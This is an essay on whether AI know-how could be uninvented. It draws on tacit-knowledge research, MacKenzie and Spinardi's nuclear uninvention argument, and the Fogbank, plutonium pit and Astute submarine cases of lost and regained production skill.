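# Can advanced AI know-how be uninvented or forgotten?

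## What it would mean to uninvent a technology

Uninventing a technology would mean losing so much of the know-how behind it that anyone who wanted it back would have to develop it again rather than copy what remained. Many writers think this never happens. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." People often say the same about artificial intelligence (AI). Open Magazine's *The Genie that Doesn’t Get Rebottled* argues that rival states and the online underworld would continue with AI whatever rules everyone else adopted. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building powerful AI, calls humanity's passage to it "inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

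These claims are separate and need separate evidence. Open Magazine's claim is about motive, since it holds that somebody will always want to use AI and that no authority can stop everybody. Amodei's is about momentum, since he expects development to continue from where it now stands. Bostrom's is about knowledge. He says people would remember a dangerous discovery and hand it down, and that if they did forget it, physicists would find it again once they resumed research. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, governments might suppress a technology that every engineer still understood, or a technology that everybody wanted might vanish because the few people able to make it had died.

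Whether a technology can be uninvented depends largely on the kind of knowledge involved, and knowledge that takes more than a sentence to pass on is easier to lose. Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear explosion needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. That method fits in one sentence and any science student could use it, so it would probably outlast the society that discovered it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom accepts that technological regress could make a once-feasible weapon infeasible again.

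### How technologies go away

Critics of the genie metaphor point to technologies that have vanished. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025), who argues that society could put AI back in its bottle, cites London's electric taxis of 1897, Concorde, leaded petrol, asbestos and the engines of the Apollo moon rockets. These examples show that technologies drop out of use, but they disappeared in several different ways, and in most cases people did not forget how to make them.

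Abandonment means that people stop making or using a technology although the know-how still exists. An opinion piece about nuclear weapons on the news site Common Dreams gives the example of the penny-farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s. Riders gave it up because it was difficult to ride and dangerous to fall off, but a competent workshop could still build one. The piece argues that nuclear weapons could be abandoned in the same way, even if people remember how to make them.

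Prohibition also leaves the know-how in place, and often the demand, so a ban lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. Governments had phased out leaded petrol worldwide by 2021 because lead damages the nervous system, but the chemistry of the additive is still in textbooks.

Losing a single factory or team removes one way of making something, while other people go on making similar things. According to Morrison, NASA no longer has the tooling and manufacturing capability that produced the Saturn V rocket's F-1 engines. Rocket engineers went on building other engines, however. Losing the production line makes the F-1 more expensive to rebuild, but it does not support Morrison's conclusion that nobody can reconstruct it.

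True uninvention is harder to find, though Antonio Stradivari's violin workshop may come close. His apprentices learned to use a varnish whose importance researchers had only just recognised three centuries later, according to the sociologist Harry Collins in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). Makers who wanted the same finish could study old violins but had nobody to ask. Even this is a partial case, since violin-making never stopped.

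### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Whether know-how can be lost in this deeper way depends on whether it is explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a computer file, can be written down, stored and copied without contact between people. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could, so it passes through practice and personal contact. These definitions follow *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), in which the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they gave the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not explain how they do it, and nobody teaches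 a child to ride from a list of instructions.

Carrigan (2007) points out in *Learning to build the bomb* that a person can acquire tacit knowledge by practising or by learning from someone who already has it. Once everyone who has it is gone, people can regain it only by practising, which is usually slower.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who said that "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Aaron Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Polanyi had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science, and if the most important part of scientific knowledge was personal, no state could take possession of it. This motive is a reason to want evidence from laboratories as well as Polanyi's word.

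In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and several lasers fitted into one room. The Canadians had the laser working in early 1968 but kept it secret until they announced it in 1970. They then published papers and received visitors from all over the world. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

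Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Twice, respondents told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

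Secrecy was part of the trouble. British universities competed with one another, and a member of the inventing laboratory admitted that what goes into an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also did not fully understand their own machine. One laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Yet lasers worked at a second British laboratory, which had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

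Collins chose this case because a new experimental device makes tacit skill unusually visible, so the case probably overstates how much an established field depends on personal contact. He also did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from papers, and somebody might reinvent it without reading any.

In his later case the gap lasted about twenty years. Physicists at Moscow State University reported that vibrating sapphire crystals lose energy extremely slowly, with a quality factor (the measure of that slowness) of up to 400 million at room temperature. Western groups could not get above about 50 million. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague later spent two separate weeks in the Glasgow laboratory. At the end of his second week, in June 1999, the team measured more than 100 million. Some of what it had learned could have gone into a paper, such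 as how short to make the thread that holds the crystal. It had also learned patience from the Russian, who would keep varying the set-up for days before he believed a reading. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins sorts such knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten. People may conceal it, or journals may not have room for it. Teacher and learner may attend to different variables, so that neither mentions the one that matters. Some things have to be pointed at. Practitioners may also not notice that something they do is important. In the extreme case, nobody can yet explain the ability, such as forming sentences in one's native language. These differences greatly affect how easily a society could forget the knowledge. Someone who asked the right questions in time could get concealed knowledge written down, but a habit that no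 practitioner has noticed will be lost when its practitioners die unless an apprentice has picked it up.

Skill can also move from people into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a technique for copying stretches of DNA. When it was new, Dennis writes, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. PCR gradually became a standard procedure inside a machine that laboratories buy, and a newcomer now needs only training on that machine. What counts as tacit knowledge therefore changes over time, and so does what can be lost. A laboratory that no longer needs the gifted technician needs the manufacturer instead, and if the machines stopped coming, somebody would have to relearn how to do PCR by hand.

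### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Making one starts with ideas about how to design a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, and how to adjust those numbers. Engineers turn these ideas into code, which must also divide the work among thousands of chips and keep running when some of them fail. Other staff gather and filter the data, much of it text from the web, books and computer programs.

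The chips then process the data for weeks or months in a training run. In the basic exercise, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and after each batch of predictions the code changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The final numbers are the weights, which are enough to run the model with suitable software and chips. To offer the model as a service, a company copies the weights onto servers that answer users' requests.

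AI capability has six layers: ideas, code, data, weights, chips and skilled people. Each can survive or be lost separately. The first four are information, so anyone who holds a copy can make another, and destroying them would require finding every copy. Chips wear out, and only factories can replace them. Skilled people have knowledge they gained by doing the work.

The line between explicit knowledge and judgment is blurry. A published idea is explicit, but knowing which published ideas are worth a very expensive training run takes judgment. Amodei describes training AI systems to follow instructions as "more an art than a science", closer to growing something than to building it, and one of Collins's laser builders spoke of a "black art". AI systems that write code and run experiments blur the line further, because they do work that used to need people but consist of weights, which anyone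 with access can copy.

### Recovery cost

Because know-how is spread over documents, equipment and people, measuring how hard a technology would be to recover is more informative than a yes or no answer to whether it can be uninvented. The measure is the time, money and people that a stated group would need to regain a stated capability after an interruption. A technology that people have merely abandoned takes few resources to recover, at least while its practitioners are alive. A technology is uninvented when recovering it would take about as many resources as developing it originally did.

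A claim that a technology has been uninvented has to say for which group, because the time and money needed to rebuild it vary so much between groups. Collins estimates that someone who had already built the simpler version of the TEA laser could build another in a few days. Newcomers to the more complex version spent perhaps six months and £2,000 on its electrodes that they could have saved by talking to their neighbours. Another British group built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to operate and gave up. Dennis, writing about nuclear programmes, calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and delay, but not to stop a determined state.

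Knowing that a technology is possible makes it easier to reinvent, and that knowledge is very hard to lose. A physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser to start took so much patience that nobody would believe in it without knowing beforehand that it worked, but "once you know it will go you can do it." Anyone rebuilding AI after an interruption would have the same advantage.

The capability has to be stated too, and for AI there are at least three to choose from.

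| Layer | To run an existing model | To rebuild an old model | To build the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Very few | Those of its time | Those, and new ones |
| Code | Software that runs the weights | Training code, or people who can rewrite it | Training code, revised for a larger or different run |
| Data | None | The original data or a substitute | More data, or better |
| Weights | Essential | Not needed | Not strictly needed, though existing models help |
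| Chips | Enough for the intended number of users | Enough for a full training run | Usually more than the last model took |
| Skilled people | A few engineers | A team that can bring a large run to completion | A team that can also judge what to try |

Running an existing model has the fewest requirements. It would still be possible if the training data and everyone who worked on the model were gone. It can also take less hardware than training did. Amodei describes powerful AI as a model whose training hardware could run millions of copies at once, so a small fraction of that hardware would be enough for a modest user. But no one can run the model without its weights, so it matters a great deal whether the developer has published them for anyone to download.

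A group that lost a model's weights and wanted the model back would have to pay for a new training run. It would know roughly what result to expect, and it might have better chips than the first builders. But the published record might not be enough to work from because, as the laser builders discovered, the original team may never have thought to mention a detail that is essential to success.

Building the next model requires most of the same things, plus knowledge that nobody has recorded because nobody has done it yet. There is no finished example to check against, and deciding what to try next depends largely on the judgment of the people now doing the work. If an accident killed the leading teams but left every disk intact, today's models would keep running, though work on their successors could stop. If the accident instead wiped the disks that hold the weights but spared the teams,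 their code and their chips, users would lose the models at once, and the teams could begin training replacements.

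## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would happen if the documents behind a technology survived but its practitioners did not, and they chose nuclear weapons as their case. Most experts thought the matter closed. One group of American defence scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it. In the text that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, the two sociologists accept that much of the written knowledge, including the physics, is now public for good. Their argument concerns what a weapons team needs besides, and it runs in four steps:

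1. Written knowledge, including equations, diagrams and computer programs, is not enough to design and build a nuclear weapon. The people doing it also need judgment about what will work.
2. They acquire this judgment by designing, making and testing weapons alongside colleagues who already have it.
3. If the work stops, nobody new acquires the judgment, and it disappears as the practitioners die.
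4. After a long enough gap ("say, two generations"), anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, because the surviving documents and hardware would not be enough to copy from.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that after such a gap, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", because a new team would have to work out the skills afresh, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier the second time. The new skills might also differ from the original ones. Archaeologists, for example, have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, but they have only limited means of telling whether they work the flint as the original makers did. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not say that nobody could ever build a bomb again, and they leave open whether the gap is likely or desirable.

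### What the designers reported

Part of the evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them. They kept to unclassified matters, so they asked how people designed weapons, not about the features of any particular weapon. By then the work relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. The designers denied that their skill had moved into the software in the way that skill with PCR moved into a machine. They said that every program was an approximation and that somebody had to know which parts of it to trust. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but had given up because it was "too dynamic".

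Manufacturing also required judgment. The plants could not practically discard every scratched part, so they reported flawed parts to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the flaws mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. Production workers also learned to fill gaps in the written specifications, which were never exact enough to guarantee a faithful copy.

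A new designer learned by working under a senior one. Even someone with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also gives about ten years, and he says that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only 50 people with this level of knowledge. But in the interviews he draws on, the person who estimated "about fifty" was referring to the late 1980s, and put the peak at about eighty, around 1976. Another interviewee counted some seventy in the late 1980s. The group was small by any of these counts, and it was shrinking by the mid-1990s.

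These witnesses had a reason to stress their own importance. Some of the testimony was part of a long campaign against a complete ban on nuclear tests, and a designer who wanted to go on testing would naturally say that no computer program could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and that the computing specialists did not claim software was enough, though they might have gained from doing so. A more serious limitation is that all but the oldest interviewees had worked only on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons have a larger margin, and how much judgment they require is open to dispute.

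### How later programmes fared

The rest of the evidence is historical, starting with the first bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

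If the trouble had lain only in finding things out for the first time, later programmes should have gone faster, especially those that had the results in writing. As far as anyone can establish the dates, all of them took longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology gives these figures for the best-documented ones:

| Programme | Began | First nuclear test | Close contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
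|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet programme comes closest to a test of whether written knowledge is enough to build a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physistic at Los Alamos and a Soviet spy, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, but nobody from the American project joined the Soviet one. Although Stalin gave the work the highest priority, copying the bomb took four years. Officials questioned why Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, wanted 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

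Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people from its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped write a manual from memory, which was supposed to spare the country from repeating the work. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The bomb took five years and differed from the American one it was meant to copy. The veterans could describe the finished product clearly, but they often did not know how their American colleagues had made the parts.

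Livermore's early failures are weaker evidence than they seem that nuclear weapons are hard to build from documents. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second design laboratory, and cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing, and it had no success until 1955. Dennis takes this as a sign of how hard it is for capable people to make a working weapon even when they have all the documents. But Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Its staff could not learn from the documents which new ideas would work, and nobody knows how a laboratory that simply followed the documents would have done.

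Pakistan's bomb program offers more direct evidence about copying, though the evidence comes from American officials and news reports. According to them, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistani engineers reportedly still needed several years to master an essential part of the design, and Dennis concludes that China's help sped them up very little.

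Governments also could not acquire the skill simply by buying machines. Iraq started its programme in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought equipment from companies in at least seven countries. But when international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found no settled, practical design. According to one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, Iraq's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also contributed to the delay by putting Iraq's reactor out of use. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete production system, but Dennis cannot see who in Libya could have run it.

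The first test in every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, which counts against the argument. If success depended on judgment that only experienced designers have, some of these beginners ought to have failed. They may have made up for their inexperience with caution and many preliminary experiments, which would fit the large staffs and long schedules. In that case, lacking that judgment made their programmes slower and more expensive but did not keep them from building a bomb. Carrigan describes a similar setback on a small scale in Iran, where engineers lost a number of enrichment machines before they worked out that technicians were mishandling the parts during assembly. They found the fault by themselves, probably after losing some weeks of work.

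The dates also don't measure how hard design is. Every programme except Livermore had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than the design did. The programmes also differed in urgency and resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how many months or years it takes to design a nuclear weapon. They also point out that three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had, so judgment may matter most at the start.

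Later programmes were also less cut off from experienced people than they appear in the table. Carrigan found that almost all successful programmes sent some of their own scientists to foreign nuclear laboratories in the early years, often under the guise of an energy programme, though they almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Some of the skill a weapons programme needs therefore exists outside weapons laboratories and would survive their closure.

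### A design on paper

An American experiment of the 1960s seems to contradict the argument. Pentagon officials wanted to know how many more countries might get the bomb, and which would be the last. In 1964 Livermore took on three physicists with recent doctorates and no knowledge of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they began in the university library and worked part-time for three years. A weapons designer eventually told them that their device, if built, would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus concludes that the obstacle for countries without nuclear weapons was a lack of plutonium or enriched uranium, not scientific know-how.

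The experiment is strong evidence against the first step of the argument, but only for the basic design of a simple weapon. Three able people with a library produced such a design without an apprenticeship. Nobody built the device, so the experiment didn't show what would have gone wrong in the workshop. Los Alamos had also started with a good deal of knowledge on paper. In April 1943, a physicist there gave the first recruits five lectures that already contained the essential idea of the bomb, with quantities, but the laboratory grew to thousands of people before it had a weapon.

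The three physicists also had help that a team working after a long gap would not have. When they wanted an experiment done, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. The project therefore drew on the designers' experience, even though the three never met them. Experienced people also judged the finished design. A country with no such people could have produced the same drawings, but it would have had to build and test the device to find out whether they were any good.

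One of the three said later that what helped them most was that "we knew it could work". Every programme after 1945 had this advantage. During the war, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The Soviet Union changed course within months of Hiroshima. In France, many people thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. Later teams also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they did not have to pursue as many at once. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people will probably always believe nuclear weapons are feasible, and that this belief alone makes reinvention more probable.

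### Relearning after a gap

Jonathan Schell, who wrote in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons, held that the knowledge of how to make them cannot be erased. If he is right, states that had disarmed might still deter one another because each would know that the others could rebuild, an idea supporters call weaponless deterrence. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, criticised this idea in a 2010 paper quoted by the website Foreign Policy In Focus. He argued that there are many levels of knowledge, and that in so specialised a field "it can be terribly hard to re-learn" what one could once do, though he did not claim that the knowledge would vanish. Some experts told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing today's American warheads might scarcely be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably.

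Schell and Ford can both be right, because they are talking about different capabilities. Knowledge of the bomb's principle will last as long as physics textbooks do. The ability to make a modern warhead, small enough for a missile and reliable enough to count on, could disappear once the last people who had built and tested one retired. A government that planned to rearm in a crisis would need a modern warhead quickly, but one willing to settle for a crude bomb might need much less skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi admit in their newspaper article that their research does not rule out this short cut, and they say that South Africa's programme took it to some extent.

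The United States had its own short gap in testing when it voluntarily stopped in 1958 and resumed three years later. Veterans of the laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the gap designers came to depend more on their computer programs and to believe them more readily, especially towards the end, as some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one test revealed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected weapons already in the arsenal. A team that is losing its judgment may well become more confident, because the people who would have raised doubts have left.

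### Maintenance without testing

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a permanent test ban to repeat this on a larger scale. They called the possible result an accidental uninvention, in which states would keep their weapons but lose the people who had designed and tested them. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and its laboratories turned from developing new weapons to maintaining old ones.

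How much knowledge this loses depends on who holds it and what work they still have to do. Dennis notes that the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons had tacit knowledge of their own, so counting only the designers leaves out people who mattered. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005), who studied the laboratories, writes that the problems after testing ended included making sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and converting old programs to run on new kinds of supercomputer. This work keeps people familiar with the weapons, and newcomers can learn from veterans while doing it.

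Because the knowledge is spread across many specialties, the retirement of a few dozen designers would not erase all of it. But a designer cannot do a machinist's job, and each specialty can lapse separately. American plants lost the ability to make a warhead material known as Fogbank and stopped producing plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, while the laboratories stayed open.

It is also uncertain how skilled people would remain if they only maintained existing weapons. Nuclear tests used to show whether a design worked, and maintenance cannot show this as clearly. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper on the loss of knowledge in the American weapons laboratories, describes an "often heated" debate among their scientists and engineers about how to maintain confidence in the stockpile under the restrictions on design and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a 1993 meeting of current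 and retired Los Alamos staff at which one participant feared that plenty of people would vouch for untested weapons, especially ones they had designed themselves.

### The conditions the argument needs

For nuclear weapons to be uninvented, their design, manufacture and maintenance would all have to stop for longer than the careers of everyone who learned by doing the work. This would have to happen almost everywhere, since one surviving programme could train people from elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi say people would also go on learning relevant skills in civilian nuclear power and some non-nuclear military technologies. A world that gave up only its nuclear weapons would therefore have a head start in rebuilding them.

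A technology can be uninvented only if the judgment needed to build it also stays out of documents and machines. Weapons designers had not managed to write theirs down by the 1990s, but skills can become explicit later, as those for PCR did, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against simply projecting the experience of the 1940s onto the present. AI meets this condition less well than bomb design did, because much of what an AI developer produces is already code and weights.

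The argument holds only if whoever wants the technology back needs more than the crudest version and is short of time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. After a long gap, in a world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, rebuilding might take long enough for other countries to detect it before it succeeded. Because lost skill would only delay a determined government, MacKenzie and Spinardi also require control over nuclear material and governments that no longer want the weapons, neither of which depends on forgetting. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex.

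## What was lost when production stopped, and what recovery cost

No nuclear-armed country has let all its weapons work lapse for two generations, so nobody has tested the uninvention argument directly. But governments have stopped making particular things for a decade or more and then wanted them again. Three such cases are well documented: Fogbank, a classified material in the American W76 submarine-launched warhead; plutonium pits for American warheads; and Britain's Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines.

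The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was responsible for recovering the first two. Much of the public evidence comes from Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) covers Fogbank, and its *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) covers pits. RAND, an American research institute, studied the Astute programme for the British Ministry of Defence in 2011.

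| | Fogbank | Plutonium pits | Astute submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | All production | Regular production | Design of new nuclear submarines |
| For how long | About 15 years | Since 1989, apart from a small batch | Almost 20 years |
| What people had written down | Few records | Hundreds of boxes of records | Drawings with little detail |
| Who was left | Almost none of the production experts | Plutonium specialists and warhead designers | Some designers, and an American shipyard |
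| Time to recover | Eight years from first plans to usable material | First W88 pit about 2007, first W87-1 pit in 2024, full capacity not before the mid-2030s | First boat 57 months late |
| Money | $69 million over budget | At least $18 billion to $24 billion | £1.35 billion over budget |

The Fogbank and Astute figures are cost overruns, while the pit figure is an estimate of what the whole new capability might cost, including the plants.

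### Fogbank

American plants made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government ended production and then dismantled the facility, apart from a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required fresh Fogbank. According to GAO, NNSA by then no longer knew how to make the material, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left.

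NNSA knew this was a risk, so it planned to build a new plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules and partly because Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and only partly resumed the next year. NNSA dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again, and because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

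In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches were faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year late.

Only $22 million of the $69 million overrun went on fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for developing the substitute after all, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby. The total was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. According to GAO, the delay to the programme almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. The loss of knowledge had made two years of practice necessary, but poor management left time for only one.

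In an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It blamed the difficulty of restarting production on the decision to close the plant, and said retirements had made restarting harder still. It said such difficulties were normal for any complex new production line. It also said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

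A third account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, appeared the same year in a Los Alamos journal. It reports that an impurity was important to the old process and that nobody had recorded this. *Curating the Stockpile*, a commentary by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours eventual disarmament, also emphasises the impurity in its summary of the finding.

On the Los Alamos account, GAO and NNSA could both be partly right. NNSA could have had the written recipe and still been unable to make usable Fogbank, because the recipe left out an impurity that mattered. The TEA laser builders had the same trouble with a transformer whose importance they had not noticed. If the original Fogbank workers did not know about the impurity either, asking them before they retired might not have helped, but keeping their production line open would have. Once engineers had found the cause, they could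 write it down, so the second generation of makers may understand the material better than the first did.

Both sides in the debate over new warheads used the loss of Fogbank know-how to support their case. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, supporters of new designs cited it as proof that the old warheads could not be maintained for ever. The group concludes that recovery needed only some emphasis, but this understates the effort, which also took a new plant and several years. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly but criticised a newspaper for reviving the issue when a different component, the arming and firing system, was holding up deliveries.

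### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made almost all the plutonium pits in today's American arsenal. It closed in 1989 because of contamination and reduced demand, not a shortage of skill. According to the foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025), fires and outdoor waste storage had released plutonium oxide, which causes cancer if inhaled, and the end of the Cold War removed the demand for ever more advanced weapons.

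On 1 October 2024 NNSA accepted the first pit for the W87-1, a warhead for a new land-based missile. After regular production stopped in 1989, the United States made no new pits for the stockpile for about 18 years. Los Alamos then made a small number for another warhead, the W88, between about 2007 and 2011, and a second gap of about 13 years followed. NNSA presented the W88 pit at the time as the return of a capability that the country had lacked since Rocky Flats closed. Yet its announcement of the W87-1 pit, NNSA (2024), gives 1989 as the year when pit production ceased, which would make this the first American pit in 35 years. GAO more carefully says that the United States has not "regularly" manufactured pits since 1989.

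The pit makers left far better records than the Fogbank makers did. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings from Rocky Flats, stored in a Denver vault. Los Alamos still uses the plant's records in its own pit work. Specialists also stayed somewhat familiar with the subject while production was stopped, because NNSA regularly took warheads apart to examine them.

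Even so, experts from several sites spent eight years developing the procedures for making and certifying the W87-1 pit. It is hard to tell how much of this was relearning. A pit for a new warhead would have required some of the same work even if Rocky Flats had never closed, especially because NNSA could no longer check its judgments with a nuclear test.

Making one acceptable pit is also much easier than making 80 a year, which the law requires by 2030. Officials told Congress in 2022 that they would miss that date. The obstacle is largely the buildings. A plant needs enough floor space and a high enough safety limit on the radioactive material that an accident could release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production*. When the service examined the question, nobody had rigorously calculated how much space or how high a limit 80 pits a year would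 require.

NNSA plans to make 50 of the 80 pits at a new plant in South Carolina. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang 2026) reports that NNSA now expects to complete the plant in September 2035 at a cost of more than $22 billion. Los Alamos is supposed to make the other 30, but it has fallen behind in installing the equipment because it had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and gave priority to finishing the first W87-1 pit. The effort to show that it had regained the skill thus slowed its work on capacity. A February 2026 memo nevertheless sets Los Alamos a target of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, which it has not yet shown it can meet.

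The full cost is still unknown. In 2023, GAO found at least $18 billion to $24 billion of potential costs in NNSA's budget plans. As of April 2026, NNSA still had no acceptable estimate for the whole programme and expected to produce one that December.

Spaulding argues that the United States does not need new pits, because the existing ones are reliable and thousands of surplus ones are in storage. The foreword says replacements will not be needed for at least 50 years, based on the only published estimate of how long pits last, though it adds that NNSA has not released an updated assessment. If this is right, the United States could manage without new pits for most of the time since 1989, so the length of that period is weak evidence of how long it needed to relearn how to make them.

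### The Astute submarines

In the three decades after its first nuclear submarine, Britain built 26 of them, 23 at the Barrow shipyard in north-west England. More than 13,000 people worked there at the peak. After the Cold War the number fell to about 3,000, and the yard turned to surface ships. RAND found that when design work on the Astute began in earnest in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since Britain had designed the previous class, the Vanguard. Barrow was still completing the last Vanguard boat then, so construction skills had less time to fade than design skills.

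The surviving drawings were of limited use to anyone without experience, because they gave little detail and craftsmen had relied on years of practice to decide how to build what was drawn. The Ministry of Defence expected modern design software to save labour on the Astute, but few British designers had used such software, and it needed extensive adaptation before it could handle anything as densely packed as a nuclear submarine. The software eventually produced more detailed drawings, but these confused workers who were used to deciding for themselves how to build things. Many of the old suppliers had also left the business, so parts that planners meant to reuse were no longer available.

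The experienced people who remained were badly placed to help. Barrow's designers had to split their time between the Astute and two surface-ship projects. The main contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine, and it based its design team in Farnborough, in the south of England, without the yard's Vanguard veterans. The ministry had handed over many of its responsibilities and cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. The scale of the trouble did not emerge until August 2002, when the programme was already more than three years late.

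Britain then bought the missing skill from the United States, which had kept it. From 2003 about 100 designers and managers from the submarine builder Electric Boat worked on the Astute, about a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the hull before joining them. One Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director at Barrow. The Royal Navy commissioned the first boat in August 2010.

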